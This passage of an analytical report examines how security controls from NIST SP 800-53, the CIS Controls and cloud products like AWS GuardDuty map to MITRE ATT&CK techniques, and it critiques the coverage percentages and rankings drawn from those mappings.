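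To identify the most important controls, Rahman and Williams rescaled six of the metrics to run from 0 to 1, reduced them to two dimensions and ran k-means clustering, which groups items with similar scores. This produced one group of 20 controls with high scores and another of 81 with low scores. The 20, which they call critical controls, cover 134 of the 135 techniques that have any control. They cover an average of 72 percent of each adversary's techniques, and at least one technique for 98 percent of adversaries. The table arranges the 20 controls by the paper's four themes, with the number of techniques for each.

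| Theme | Controls |
|---|---|
| Secure access to the system | AC-2 Account Management (66), AC-3 Access Enforcement (91), AC-4 Information Flow Enforcement (67), CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change (51), IA-2 Identification and Authentication (60) |
| Apply the right configurations | AC-5 Separation of Duties (53), AC-6 Least Privilege (83), CM-2 Baseline Configuration (97), CM-6 Configuration Settings (111), CM-7 Least Functionality (85), CM-8 System Component Inventory (42), SI-7 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity (70) |
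| Find and reduce weaknesses | CA-8 Penetration Testing (34), RA-5 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning (46), SI-2 Flaw Remediation (34), SI-3 Malicious Code Protection (81), SI-10 Information Input Validation (36) |
| Observe systems and controls | CA-7 Continuous Monitoring (84), SC-7 Boundary Protection (68), SI-4 System Monitoring (120) |

These are the 20 controls with the highest technique counts, so sorting by that count alone produces the same list. Rahman and Williams call technique coverage the most important of their metrics because the same eight controls rank highest on most of the others. The order varies slightly. SI-3, which mostly means antivirus software, is eighth by technique coverage but third by adversary technique coverage, probably because four-fifths of the adversaries are malware.

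Almost all of the 72 percent comes from SI-4, which alone covers 71 percent of the average adversary's techniques. The other 19 controls together add only one percentage point. All 101 controls together could cover only about 73 percent, because the remaining 27 percent of techniques have no controls mapped to them.

### Choosing a set of controls

An organization needs a set of controls, but a ranking scores each control separately, so two that rank high may cover the same techniques. Finding the fewest controls whose mapped techniques together include every technique is known as the set-cover problem. In a variant called maximum coverage, the organization can implement only a fixed number of controls and wants to cover as many techniques as it can.

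A simple way to tackle either version is the greedy method, which repeatedly adds the control that covers the most techniques not yet covered, until all are covered or the money runs out. The table below lists six techniques and sub-techniques from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's v14.1 mapping, with some of their controls.

| Technique | SI-4 | CM-2 | CM-6 | SI-3 | SI-7 | AC-17 | CM-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
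| Data Obfuscation (T1001) | x | x | x | x | | | |
| SSH (T1021.004) | x | x | x | | | x | |
| Data from Removable Media (T1025) | x | | | x | | | |
| Software Packing (T1027.002) | x | | | x | x | | |
| Invalid Code Signature (T1036.001) | x | x | x | | x | | |
| Logon Script (Windows) (T1037.001) | | | | | | x | x |

The greedy method starts with SI-4, which covers five of the six techniques. Either AC-17 or CM-7 covers the remaining one, the logon script, so two controls are enough. The four controls with the most marks, SI-4, CM-2, CM-6 and SI-3, would still leave the logon script uncovered. CM-2 and CM-6 have identical columns here, so using both covers no more than using one.

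Now suppose that the organization rules out SI-4 because monitoring alone doesn't block anything:

| Step | Control chosen | Newly covered | Techniques left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SI-3 (tied with CM-2 and CM-6) | Data Obfuscation, Data from Removable Media, Software Packing | 3 |
| 2 | CM-6 (tied with CM-2 and AC-17) | SSH, Invalid Code Signature | 1 |
| 3 | AC-17 (tied with CM-7) | Logon Script (Windows) | 0 |

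Without SI-4, the minimum is three controls. The greedy method doesn't always find the minimum, but for any fixed number of controls it reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage. The study has only 101 controls and 135 techniques, so standard optimization software could probably find the exact answer in seconds. Rahman and Williams didn't try this. SI-4 covers 120 techniques and their other 19 controls add only 14, so far fewer than 20 controls would probably cover the same 134.

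The method can also account for cost, which the study leaves out. At each step, the organization divides the number of techniques a control would newly cover by the control's cost, then picks the control with the highest result. An administrator can set a lockout limit under AC-7 in a few minutes, while SI-4 may require people to watch alarms day and night. Rahman and Williams say existing methods that weigh controls against a budget could use their scores.

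### Alternatives or parts of one defense

Set cover counts a technique as covered once one control mapped to it is selected. That makes sense only if any one of the mapped controls is enough on its own, and the mapping doesn't record whether it is.

Unsecured Credentials, in which attackers look for passwords and keys left in insecure places, is mapped to 35 controls, more than any other technique in the study. Rahman and Williams interpret such a count in two incompatible ways. Their redundancy metric treats the other 34 controls as alternatives if one fails. But when they discuss this technique, they take the 35 controls as a sign that no single control is enough and that an organization may have to combine them. The data don't support one interpretation over the other.

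There are at least four ways in which three controls for the same technique could relate to each other:

| Relationship | Protection from one control | Protection from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives, each sufficient | Full | Full |
| Parts of one defense, all necessary | None | Full |
| Independent layers, each stopping half of the attempts | Half | Seven-eighths |
| Each for a different form of the attack | One form | All three forms |

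The coverage figure is the same in all four cases.

Unsecured Credentials is partly the fourth case. One form of it is reading a private key from a file, which file permissions under AC-3 can stop. Another is requesting temporary credentials from a cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that supplies them to programs on a rented machine. A network rule under SC-7 can stop that request, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the key file, and file permissions don't block the request. The technique is also partly the third case. If the attacker has taken over the account that owns the key file, permissions won't help, and monitoring under SI-4 may be the only one of these controls that still can.

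A planner could require two controls for each technique before counting it as covered. In the six-technique example, this raises the minimum number of controls from two to five. It gives some protection if a single control fails, but two may still be too few for some techniques and more than others need. To decide how many a technique needs, someone has to read the technique and its controls and think through the attack, which is work people hope a mapping will save them.

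### Controls and techniques with no entries

Rahman and Williams write that the other 197 controls "cannot mitigate any technique", but nobody had checked most of them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense excluded nine control families from the start, and these contain 115 of the 298 controls. Only two of the 115 have an entry, IR-5 and MA-5 (Maintenance Personnel), and both entries break the scope rules. The Center also removed the policy control that opens each of the other 11 families. In total, 124 of the 197 controls (63 percent) have no entries because of decisions about scope.

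Some of the controls missing from the study were mapped later. Its 101 controls include none from the Supply Chain Risk Management (SR) family, but by v14.1 the Center had mapped four SR controls, with 52 pairs. It had also added CM-12, which requires an organization to know where its information is. An organization that dropped these controls in 2022 because the mapping showed them mitigating nothing would have relied on incomplete data.

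The 53 techniques without a control have a similar problem. Sixteen belong to Reconnaissance and Resource Development, which the Center deliberately left out. Rahman and Williams accept that controls against these techniques are hardly feasible, because the attackers work on their own machines.

For Discovery, however, Rahman and Williams call for new controls, and the data don't support this. Ordinary programs routinely ask Windows for its version number or list the files in a folder, so a defender could block little of this activity. A monitoring system can still detect when an unfamiliar program does several of these things in a row, and SI-4 already requires monitoring. The mapping links SI-4 to only six of the 29 Discovery techniques, probably because it starts from ATT&CK's mitigations and ATT&CK has few for Discovery. Rahman and Williams also advise organizations to prioritize detecting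 these techniques, which is better advice and needs no new control.

### Why broadly worded controls win

Rahman and Williams say they didn't investigate why SI-4 ranks first on six of the seven metrics. The most likely reason is again broad wording. If NIST had written separate controls for monitoring networks, laptops and cloud accounts, each would be mapped to fewer techniques and rank lower, although the protection would be the same. CM-6 is mapped to more than 18 times as many techniques as AC-7, although AC-7's lockout limit is itself a configuration setting.

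The choice of mapping also affects which controls rank highest. A GitHub project, *security controls*, counted how often NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a higher-level list of security goals, refers to each SP 800-53 control. CA-7 and SI-4 are near the top of that ranking too, along with CP-2 (Contingency Plan), IR-4 (Incident Handling) and IR-8 (Incident Response Plan). In the study, CP-2 is mapped to five techniques, and IR-4 and IR-8 are mapped to none.

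A control mapped to relatively few techniques can still matter, as an example from the study's introduction shows. In the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator, the attackers logged in to a VPN with an already compromised password. Rahman and Williams describe this as a violation of IA-5, Authenticator Management. IA-5 is mapped to 23 techniques and ranks 24th, just outside their list of 20 critical controls. A company could adopt all 20 and still leave that password in use. IA-2 is on the list, but its base control allows anyone with a correct password to log in. AC-2 would have helped only if the company had closed the account.

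### Comparison with real losses

A better test of the ranking is whether companies that have the top controls suffer fewer incidents. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, that compare security measures with what happened to real organizations. The most consistent predictor of incidents was an organization's attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach, followed by how slowly the organization installed patches.

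One of the 18 studies, from the insurance broker Marsh, matched companies' questionnaire answers with their claims. A higher number in the table means a greater reduction in claims. The mapping to SP 800-53 controls is approximate.

| Measure | Marsh's figure | Closest control | Techniques in Rahman and Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | CM-6 | 111 |
| Privileged access management | 2.92 | AC-6 | 83 |
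| Endpoint monitoring | 2.23 | SI-4 | 120 |
| Security training | 1.76 | AT-2 | Not considered |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | SI-8 | 5 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | IA-2 | 60 |

Both studies rank secure configuration highly. They differ on training, which did better than multi-factor authentication in Marsh's data but belongs to a family that the mapping excludes. They also differ on patching. SI-2, the control that requires it, is only joint 19th in Rahman and Williams. The contrast is sharpest for software that its maker no longer supports. The insurer Coalition found that organizations running it were 3.69 times more likely to file a claim, the largest effect in its study, but SA-22, the control on unsupported components, is mapped to three techniques and ranks joint 75th.

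These figures show correlation, not causation. A company that hardens its systems is probably better run in other ways, and Marsh didn't adjust for that. Even so, unlike a count of techniques, the studies measure losses.

The review's main conclusion is that how an organization implements a control matters more than whether it has one. Its best example is multi-factor authentication, which cut the risk to individual accounts by 99 percent in a Microsoft study. In Marsh's data on whole companies, however, multi-factor authentication had the weakest effect of the 11 controls, possibly because many companies had rolled it out inconsistently. A yes-or-no mapping can't show how well a control is implemented. *Mapping Cyber Resiliency to the ATT&CK Framework* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2021), from a separate MITRE project, is more careful on this point and lists only "potential effects"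 of controls that an organization has properly tailored, implemented and used.

### What the ranking is still good for

Most organizations would learn little from the list about which controls to adopt, because 19 of the 20 are already in NIST's Moderate baseline and the other, CA-8 (Penetration Testing), is in High. The list is more useful to the readers Rahman and Williams had in mind, companies outside government that have no baseline and want to know where to begin.

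The breakdown by tactic is more informative than the overall ranking. For example, AC-6 covers seven of the nine Initial Access techniques, the same number as CM-6 and more than SI-4. But it covers none of the 16 techniques for Command and Control, the tactic in which attackers communicate with machines they have taken over. This is plausible, because limiting what an account may do doesn't stop traffic. An organization concerned about one stage of an attack can start from the column for that tactic.

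Rahman and Williams also suggest replacing their 669 adversaries with the groups that attack a company's own industry, so that irrelevant malware would count for much less in the ranking. Another suggestion is to turn the techniques mapped to a control into assessment questions. For example, SI-4 is mapped to User Execution, a technique in which an attacker gets someone to open a malicious file or run a command. An assessor can therefore ask whether the company's monitoring records the commands that people run, and whether it covers phones as well as desktops. These questions are useful even if the mapping shows only that a control is relevant to a technique.

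Other researchers have ranked controls in a similar way but from different inputs. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from CACR, a center at Indiana University, gives each CIS safeguard a point for every appearance in three studies that used different methods. The 12 safeguards with the most points include three on multi-factor authentication and one on isolated backups, but none on monitoring, which Rahman and Williams rank first.

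*Closing the Chain* (2025) starts from three software supply chain attacks: SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils. Its researchers labeled the events of each attack with techniques from ATT&CK v16.1 and with tasks from P-SSCRM, a framework that merges ten sets of supply chain guidance. A companion mapping, *Your ATs to Ts* (2025), lets an organization look up which of those tasks mitigate a given technique. An organization that starts from a few attacks it fears avoids weighting every ATT&CK technique equally, though the links between techniques and tasks still depend on judgment.

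Rahman and Williams published their data and code so that others could repeat the analysis when ATT&CK or the mapping changed, but nobody appears to have published a rerun. The top of the ranking would probably look much the same. Open Security Architecture's *SI-04 Information System Monitoring Tools And Techniques*, which uses the Center's mapping for ATT&CK v16.1, lists 375 techniques and sub-techniques under SI-4, or 57 percent of all those in that version. The study's 64 percent isn't directly comparable because it counts only techniques, not sub-techniques. Only nine of the 375 fall under Discovery.

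## The CIS Controls and the Community Defense Model

Rahman and Williams wrote for companies that have no baseline and want to know where to begin. The older CIS Controls serve the same purpose. They date from 2008, and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, now maintains them. Version 8 has 18 controls and 153 safeguards, according to CIS (2021). A CIS control is broader than a control in SP 800-53. It covers an area of work, such as data protection, and its safeguards are the actions within that area.

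CIS sorts the safeguards into three implementation groups by difficulty and cost. It calls the easiest and cheapest group, IG1, "essential cyber hygiene" and wants every organization to start there. IG1 has 56 safeguards, CIS's Curtis Dukes told Erlin in an interview for Tripwire, a security software company. The second and third groups contain the other 97, for organizations that face more sophisticated attackers or have more critical data to protect. The groups serve roughly the same purpose as NIST's baselines, but NIST's are based on the harm that a breach would cause, while IG1 is based on what almost any organization can manage.

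CIS uses ATT&CK to check whether this order makes sense. The analysis is called the Community Defense Model, and CIS published version 2.0 in September 2021. The best-known result is that the CIS Controls "defend against" 86 percent of ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques.

### How CIS built the model

The calculation has four steps:

1. CIS made a master mapping between its safeguards and ATT&CK v8.2. Like the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, it worked from ATT&CK's own mitigations. Under each mitigation it kept only the techniques and sub-techniques that a safeguard can mitigate or detect (CIS).
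2. It chose five types of attack from reports on real incidents: malware, ransomware, web application hacking, insider privilege and misuse, and targeted intrusions. The main source was Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. Dukes puts the total at 35 sources.
3. For each type it listed the techniques that attackers use, and called the list an attack pattern.
4. It looked up each listed technique in the master mapping and calculated the share with at least one safeguard. It did this for IG1 and for the full set.

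A guest post on Tripwire's blog explains the model's two terms for what a safeguard contributes. Security function is the safeguard's ability to defend against techniques, regardless of the attack. Security value is its benefit against a particular attack or group of attacks.

The first step maps a safeguard to a technique if the safeguard prevents or detects it, even though Dukes describes the safeguards as preventive measures. A mark is therefore weaker evidence of prevention than one in the Center's mapping, which is about prevention.

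The third step is also less clear than it looks. CIS's *Cyber-Attack Defense* defines an attack pattern as the techniques "required to execute an attack", but CIS compiled the lists from many incidents, and each attacker uses only a few of the listed techniques. No single ransomware gang, for example, uses every technique that ransomware gangs have ever used. If an attacker did need every technique on the list, blocking any one of them would stop the attack, and a defender with 77 percent coverage would be very safe.

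### The percentages

CIS gives these figures for the two sets of safeguards:

| Techniques and sub-techniques counted | IG1 | All safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in ATT&CK v8.2 | 74% | 86% |
| Those used in the five attack types together | 77% | 91% |
| Those used in ransomware attacks | 78% | 92% |

For the other four attack types, IG1 scores 77 percent on malware, 83 percent on targeted intrusions, and 86 percent on both web application hacking and insider misuse. The five types average 82 percent, so the combined score of 77 percent can't be their average. CIS presumably merged the five lists and counted each technique once, which gives the longest list the most influence.

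ATT&CK had very roughly 550 techniques and sub-techniques at the time, going by Bergeron's count of later additions, so the 14 percent that no safeguard covers would be about 75. Many of them are probably steps attackers take before breaking in, such as researching a target or renting servers.

CIS takes the figures as proof that a few simple, well-chosen measures can achieve a lot. IG1 has 37 percent of the safeguards and covers 74 percent of ATT&CK, and the other 97 safeguards add only 12 percentage points. The same reasoning, though, makes those 97 look hardly worth implementing for anyone, because coverage doesn't measure the benefit of a second layer of defense.

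The figure for targeted intrusions is also odd. IG1 scores higher against them than against ordinary malware, even though they are typically the work of skilled attackers and CIS tells organizations that face such attackers to go beyond IG1. If the percentages measured protection, a small company with only basic safeguards would be safer from a foreign intelligence service than from a common computer virus. CIS's advice is right, and the percentages are a poor guide to which organizations need more than IG1.

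The CIS figures also can't be compared directly with those for SP 800-53. In Rahman and Williams's data, all the mapped SP 800-53 controls together cover 135 of 188 techniques, or 72 percent, which is slightly less than CIS reports for IG1 alone. But SP 800-53 is a much larger catalog, and the 56 basic actions in IG1 are unlikely to protect a company better than all of it. The difference could easily come from the methods. The two analyses used different versions of ATT&CK, CIS counted sub-techniques separately, and the Center excluded nine control families and any control that only monitors.

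### Safeguard 4.1 in the calculation

CIS found that Safeguard 4.1 was the most effective against the five attack types. An organization implements it by establishing and maintaining a secure configuration process for its devices and software, and by reviewing the documentation every year (CIS). The safeguard belongs to all three implementation groups.

In the first step, Safeguard 4.1 gets a mark for each technique that a secure configuration would hinder. Dukes gave Erlin two reasons why it has so many marks: attackers come in through unnecessarily open ports and protocols, and insiders misuse access they didn't need. In the later steps, CIS counts how many of the marked techniques appear in each attack pattern. The table shows this for an invented attack type with 13 techniques in three stages.

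| Stage | Techniques | With a mark for 4.1 | With a mark for any IG1 safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Spreading through the network | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Stealing or destroying data | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 7 (54%) | 10 (77%) |

Safeguard 4.1 alone covers seven techniques, or 54 percent of this pattern. If no other safeguard covers more than five, 4.1 ranks first and CIS would call it the most effective. But if other IG1 safeguards also cover the same seven techniques, a company that skipped 4.1 would still have 77 percent coverage. Dukes says the model shows the impact of leaving out any individual safeguard, but a count of marks doesn't measure that impact unless it also accounts for overlaps.

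Broad wording helps 4.1 just as it helps CM-6, the SP 800-53 control on configuration settings. But 4.1 is a step further from the attack than CM-6, because it requires a process, which blocks nothing until someone uses it to close a port or remove an account's unneeded rights. CIS now seems to agree. Version 8 classed 4.1 under "Protect" and applied it to applications, while the current text requires a "documented" process and classes it under "Govern" and documentation (CIS).

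CIS doesn't treat all process safeguards so generously. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, an article written in CIS's voice, says that ATT&CK may not include foundational safeguards, such as keeping track of devices and software, as defensive measures, although other safeguards depend on them. For example, CIS lists safeguard 2.1, the software inventory, as a prerequisite for safeguard 4.1, since an organization can't securely configure a program it doesn't know it has. A company that chose safeguards by their marks alone might put the inventory near the bottom of its list and then be unable to properly carry out 4.1, which would be at the top.

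### How 77 percent coverage can leave a path open

In the invented attack type, IG1 covers ten of the 13 techniques and leaves one uncovered at each stage. Suppose the uncovered techniques are breaking in through a supplier's tampered software update, spreading through a session that an administrator has left open, and copying files out through a web service that the staff use every day. An attacker who uses all three steals the files without encountering any IG1 safeguard.

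If the three uncovered techniques all belonged to the first stage, coverage would still be 77 percent, but every attacker would have to get past a safeguard in both the second and third stages. The percentage can therefore be the same whether or not a company has a path that no safeguard covers.

More generally, if an attack has k stages and its pattern has n techniques, k uncovered techniques, one in each stage, are enough to leave a path open. Coverage can therefore be as high as (n − k) / n while such a path exists. With ATT&CK's 14 tactics and about 550 entries, that is 97 percent. Real attacks usually have fewer than 14 stages, so they need even fewer gaps.

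An attacker can still succeed with a technique that counts as covered. Suppose a company adopts Safeguard 4.1 and applies a good configuration standard to 990 of its 1,000 machines. Every technique mapped to 4.1 then counts as covered, but if one of the other ten machines is an old file server with remote access enabled and a default password, an attacker can log in to it in seconds.

The percentage also doesn't measure how many attacks fail. Because every technique has equal weight, an organization with 50 percent coverage whose safeguards address the few methods that most ransomware gangs use could stop more attacks than one with 77 percent. When CIS maps its configuration guides to ATT&CK, it says cautiously that a recommendation "potentially mitigates, or disrupts" a step in an attack. It makes a stronger claim in its 2021 press release, where it calls the CIS Controls "highly effective"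 and cites the 86 percent as the evidence.

### What changed after version 1

CIS (2020) published the first version of the model in July 2020, for version 7.1 of the CIS Controls, which had 20 controls and more than 170 safeguards. It used ATT&CK v6.3. These are the figures that can be compared with version 2:

| Measure | Version 1 (2020) | Version 2 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| All of ATT&CK, all safeguards | 83% | 86% |
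| All of ATT&CK, IG1 | about 62% | 74% |
| Ransomware, all safeguards | 90% | 92% |
| Malware, IG1 | 79% | 77% |
| Insider misuse, IG1 | 100% | 86% |

The 62 percent figure comes from CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model*, which says the analysis focused on five of the tactics. The two IG1 figures for all of ATT&CK may therefore not be quite comparable.

Version 1 also reported 100 percent for web application hacking, with all safeguards in place. Mitchell (2020), in *Center for Internet Security white paper matches controls to cyber attack techniques*, quotes the claim that organizations can defend against "100% of instances" of these techniques. Readers could reasonably conclude that no such attack would succeed. But the same paper conceded that the model was "not the final answer", and the later Help Net Security article says that 100 percent is difficult to reach for any type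 of attack because some techniques have no defense.

The perfect scores probably came partly from a shortcut in the first master mapping, which linked safeguards to ATT&CK's mitigations instead of to individual techniques. A safeguard that matched a mitigation could get credit for every technique under it. For example, ATT&CK's Account Use Policies mitigation includes lockouts and the expiry of old accounts. A safeguard that only closes dormant accounts fits this mitigation, so it could get credit against password spraying, even though most sprayed accounts are in daily use. Version 2 checks each technique separately, down to sub-techniques, which ATT&CK v6.3 didn't yet have.

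Stricter mapping should lower the scores, and the score for insider misuse did fall by 14 points, but the overall scores rose. In version 1, the complete set of safeguards covered 80 percent of the techniques used in targeted intrusions. A year later, IG1 alone covered 83 percent, though nobody's defenses had improved. CIS had changed the safeguards, the version of ATT&CK, the mapping rule and the incident reports all at once, and scores rose by as much as 12 points or fell by as much as 14. A difference of five or ten points between two sets of safeguards therefore probably means little.

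### CIS as judge of its own work

CIS wrote the safeguards, chose the attack types, drew up the lists, made the mapping and announced the results. It says the model "affirms" the order of the implementation groups, but it had settled on those groups before it built the model. The analysis was unlikely to contradict that order. The percentages compare IG1 only with the full set that contains it, and almost any 56 broadly worded safeguards would cover a large part of ATT&CK. A more demanding test would compare IG1 with other sets of 56, or with the set selected by a greedy search. If IG1 came close to the best of these while costing less, the result would support CIS's choice.

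CIS also has an interest in which safeguard comes first. It publishes the CIS Benchmarks, detailed secure settings for individual products such as Windows, and cites the result for Safeguard 4.1 as a reason to use them. The conflict of interest probably made little difference here, because Rahman and Williams, who had no stake, also ranked configuration near the top.

CIS defends the model mainly by pointing to its openness. Dukes told Erlin that anyone can see which data sources CIS used and which recommendations it drew from them. CIS has also published the master mapping as a spreadsheet, so an outsider who disagrees with a mark can delete it and recalculate the percentages. Tripwire wrote a script that turns the spreadsheet into a display for ATT&CK Navigator, MITRE's tool for viewing techniques. Before the model existed, CIS asked its community of experts which safeguards mattered most,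 and outsiders had no way to check their answers.

The other part of its case is that CIS saves small companies labor. Few of them have anyone who could turn dozens of threat reports into a list of tasks, and it would be wasteful for each to try when CIS can do it once for all of them. The Tripwire guest post argues that small organizations faced with the whole catalog and ATT&CK often give up and improvise. The most useful thing CIS offers such a company is an order of work, with 56 tasks to do before considering the rest. This is good advice, and it would be just as good without the percentages, because the 56 are cheap and several of the others depend on them.

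### Whether CIS has updated the model

The master mapping is old. The download page (CIS, 2024) is dated May 2024 but still offers version 8 of the CIS Controls mapped to ATT&CK v8.2. The file that Tripwire's script reads has the date May 26, 2021 in its name.

Version 8.1 of the CIS Controls, released in June 2024, hardly matters here. CIS describes it as an iterative update that clarified some safeguards, revised the asset types they apply to and added the "Governance" function. The age of the ATT&CK version matters much more. ATT&CK v8.2 is twelve major versions behind v20, which has well over 100 more techniques and sub-techniques, so the 86 percent can't be treated as a share of ATT&CK today. CIS does keep some of its other mappings current, and in November 2026 it published one between version 8.1 of the Controls and a set of security goals from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity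 agency.

In the June webinar *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), CIS presented version 3.0 of the model and said it would be released that year. The main addition is a view of the attack lifecycle, which shows at what point in an attack a safeguard stops the attacker. This could help with the open-path problem, because a company could see whether it has safeguards at every stage or many at only one. The company would still need to know whether those safeguards work.

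### Whether the safeguards reduce incidents

CIS's evidence on this is informal. Dukes told Erlin that whenever he has traced a large breach to its root cause, a little prevention would have stopped it. The Help Net Security article claims that many studies have found poor hygiene behind virtually all successful attacks, but it doesn't name any. Even if both are right, looking only at companies that suffered a breach can't show how much a safeguard helps, because many companies that escaped may have had the same gaps.

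Insurance data are better because they include companies that made no claim. In the Marsh study, hardening had by far the strongest link with fewer claims, which fits CIS's emphasis on secure configuration. Marsh's measure was closer to the intended result of Safeguard 4.1 than to the safeguard itself, since a company can have a secure configuration process without having hardened its machines.

The other loss data described there also favor IG1, which includes safeguards on unsupported software (2.2), automatic patching and staff training. The evidence for all three was stronger than a ranking by technique count would suggest. On these points, experts who chose safeguards by cost and experience matched the loss data better than that ranking would.

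However, Marsh looked at measures one at a time, not at IG1 as a package. A direct test would compare the insurance claims of companies that have all 56 safeguards with those of similar companies that don't. It would also need to check how thoroughly each company had put the safeguards in place, because IG1 includes multi-factor authentication, and inconsistent rollouts may explain that measure's weak result in Marsh's data.

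## Mappings for cloud platforms and vendor products

SP 800-53 and the CIS Controls require an organization to monitor its systems, but they don't name a product that does it. A company that rents computers and storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Google has dozens of security features in its account and may not know which would help against a given technique, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also mapped such features to ATT&CK. Its first product mapping, for Microsoft's Azure cloud, came out in June 2021, and one for Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed that year. *Announcing MITRE ATT&CK mappings for Google Cloud security capabilities* (Ninichuck and Ghanizada, 2022) introduced a third, with 49 Google controls. The Center later added Microsoft 365, which includes Microsoft's email and office software, and Intel vPro, a line of business PC hardware.

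These mappings differ from the one for SP 800-53 in an important way: the Center grades each entry.

### The scoring rubric

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Rubric* applies to all five product mappings. Each entry has a function and a grade. The function is one of three:

- Protect: the feature prevents the technique or limits its impact.
- Detect: the feature identifies that someone may be using the technique.
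- Respond: the feature does something about a technique that has already succeeded.

A feature can have a separate entry for each function. Each entry is graded Minimal, Partial or Significant. For protection and detection, the grade depends on up to three factors. Coverage is how much of the technique's behavior the feature addresses, judged against both ATT&CK's description and its examples of real attacks. The temporal factor is how often the feature runs, such as continuously, once a day or only after another event. Accuracy applies only to detection and concerns false alarms and missed attacks. For responses, the grade depends mainly on what the feature does.

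| Grade | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low coverage, whatever the other factors | Low or uncertain coverage, whatever the other factors | Gives an analyst more information, such as a label on an event |
| Partial | Medium to high coverage, operating within hours or days | Medium to high coverage, operating within hours or days, with unknown or suboptimal accuracy or timing | Contains the incident, for example by quarantining a file or disabling an account |
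| Significant | High coverage, in seconds or a few minutes | High coverage, in seconds or a few minutes, with few false alarms or missed attacks | Removes the threat, for example by deleting malware or forcing a password change |

The rubric has no numbers for low, medium and high coverage, so two careful analysts could grade the same feature differently. It also has no matching row for a protective feature with medium coverage that works instantly, because such a feature is too narrow for Significant and too fast for Partial as written. An analyst would presumably choose Partial.

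A technique's grade also depends on its sub-techniques. If a feature gives Significant protection against only a few of them, the analyst should lower the grade for the whole technique, using their discretion to decide by how much. Similarly, a feature that responds to one sub-technique by removing the threat, but does nothing about most of the others, gets a response grade of Minimal for the parent technique. Sub-techniques that exist only on an operating system the platform doesn't support, such as macOS on Azure, don't lower the grade.

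The Center discourages the Minimal grade for a single sub-technique. If a feature could technically help but nobody would use it for that purpose, analysts should leave the entry out. A missing entry can therefore mean that the feature helps, but too little to be practical.

### From Amazon's documentation to a grade

Amazon GuardDuty monitors a customer's AWS account for suspicious activity and raises alerts, called findings. It might detect techniques such as Data from Cloud Storage Object (T1530), in which an attacker copies files out of online storage, which on AWS is usually S3.

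The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* has five steps, and the GuardDuty entry shows what each involves.

1. The analyst identifies the platform's own security features. GuardDuty qualifies because Amazon provides it as a service in its own right.
2. The analyst reads the documentation. For S3, GuardDuty uses a log of requests to the storage service. AWS explains, for example, that one finding appears when an account with no history of using S3 suddenly lists the stored files, or does so from an unusual location.
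3. The analyst goes through ATT&CK for techniques that the feature could mitigate, and T1530 is an obvious match.
4. The analyst chooses a function and a grade. A finding tells the customer about a suspicious download but doesn't stop it, so the function is detect. The grade is Partial.
5. The analyst records the pair with the function, the grade, a comment and links to the documentation.

In the AWS data, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) supports this grade with a list of eight findings, two of which appear twice. Three concern requests from internet addresses on a list of known or suspected attackers, and one concerns Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Three more detect versions of Linux made for hacking. The eighth, Exfiltration:S3/ObjectRead.Unusual, detects someone reading files in an unusual way.

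The Center doesn't explain why the grade for T1530 is Partial and not Significant. One reason is probably that the findings detect only certain kinds of suspicious behavior. The Center gives that as one reason for capping the grade at Partial in its entry for Credentials In Files, which relies on many of the same findings.

AWS retired the eighth finding in July 2022, and customers can't reactivate it (AWS, *Retired finding types*, 2025). The Center still cites this finding in its AWS data, which it last updated in December 2024. The other seven findings depend on a suspicious address or operating system, so someone who logs in with a stolen password from an ordinary laptop and home connection could copy an entire bucket without triggering any of them.

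GuardDuty may catch this thief anyway. In July 2022, AWS introduced five findings for S3 (AWS, 2022), including Exfiltration:S3/AnomalousBehavior, which comes with details such as where people usually access the bucket from and how many files the user normally retrieves. Partial may therefore still be the right grade, but the Center's stated evidence for it is out of date. The Center's links also lead to a general page and to the documentation on port scans of virtual machines, rather than to the page about S3.

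Azure has a similar service, Defender for Storage. These are some of its detection grades from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, whose current Azure mapping has 786 entries:

| Technique | Grade | The Center's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | Significant | Malicious access can trigger a variety of alerts |
| Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) | Significant | Alerts on suspicious addresses, Tor and anonymous access |
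| Transfer Data to Cloud Account (T1537) | Partial | Alerts on unusually large downloads, but none specific to transfers between cloud accounts |
| Data Destruction (T1485) | Minimal | Alerts on unusual deletions, but perhaps not if an attacker disables backups |
| Valid Accounts (T1078) | Minimal | Detects only one of the sub-techniques, Cloud Accounts |

The last row shows that a sub-technique can have a different grade from its parent technique. Defender for Storage gets Significant for stolen cloud accounts but Minimal for stolen accounts in general, so a customer who looked up only the parent technique would underrate its protection against stolen cloud accounts.

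The first row is harder to interpret because neither comment explains why Defender for Storage is rated Significant and GuardDuty Partial for the same technique. Microsoft's service may handle the technique better, or the two analysts may have applied different standards, so the difference is not a good reason to choose one cloud over the other.

### What a product entry adds, and what it loses

The SP 800-53 mapping pairs AC-7, the lockout control, with all four forms of Brute Force and gives each pairing the same label. In the more detailed AWS data, GuardDuty has a Minimal grade for detecting password guessing, spraying and credential stuffing, because it watches only certain protocols. It has no entry for password cracking, which happens on the attacker's own machine. Amazon Cognito, a service that handles logins for apps, has a Significant grade for protecting against all four, because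 its multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity even from someone who has cracked the password. The SP 800-53 mapping has no separate entry for multi-factor authentication, because it omits the control enhancements that require it.

The same is true of the two exfiltration techniques that share seven SP 800-53 controls. GuardDuty has a Minimal detection grade for Scheduled Transfer, based on a finding for unusual traffic volume. It has no entry for Data Transfer Size Limits, a technique attackers use to avoid this kind of alarm.

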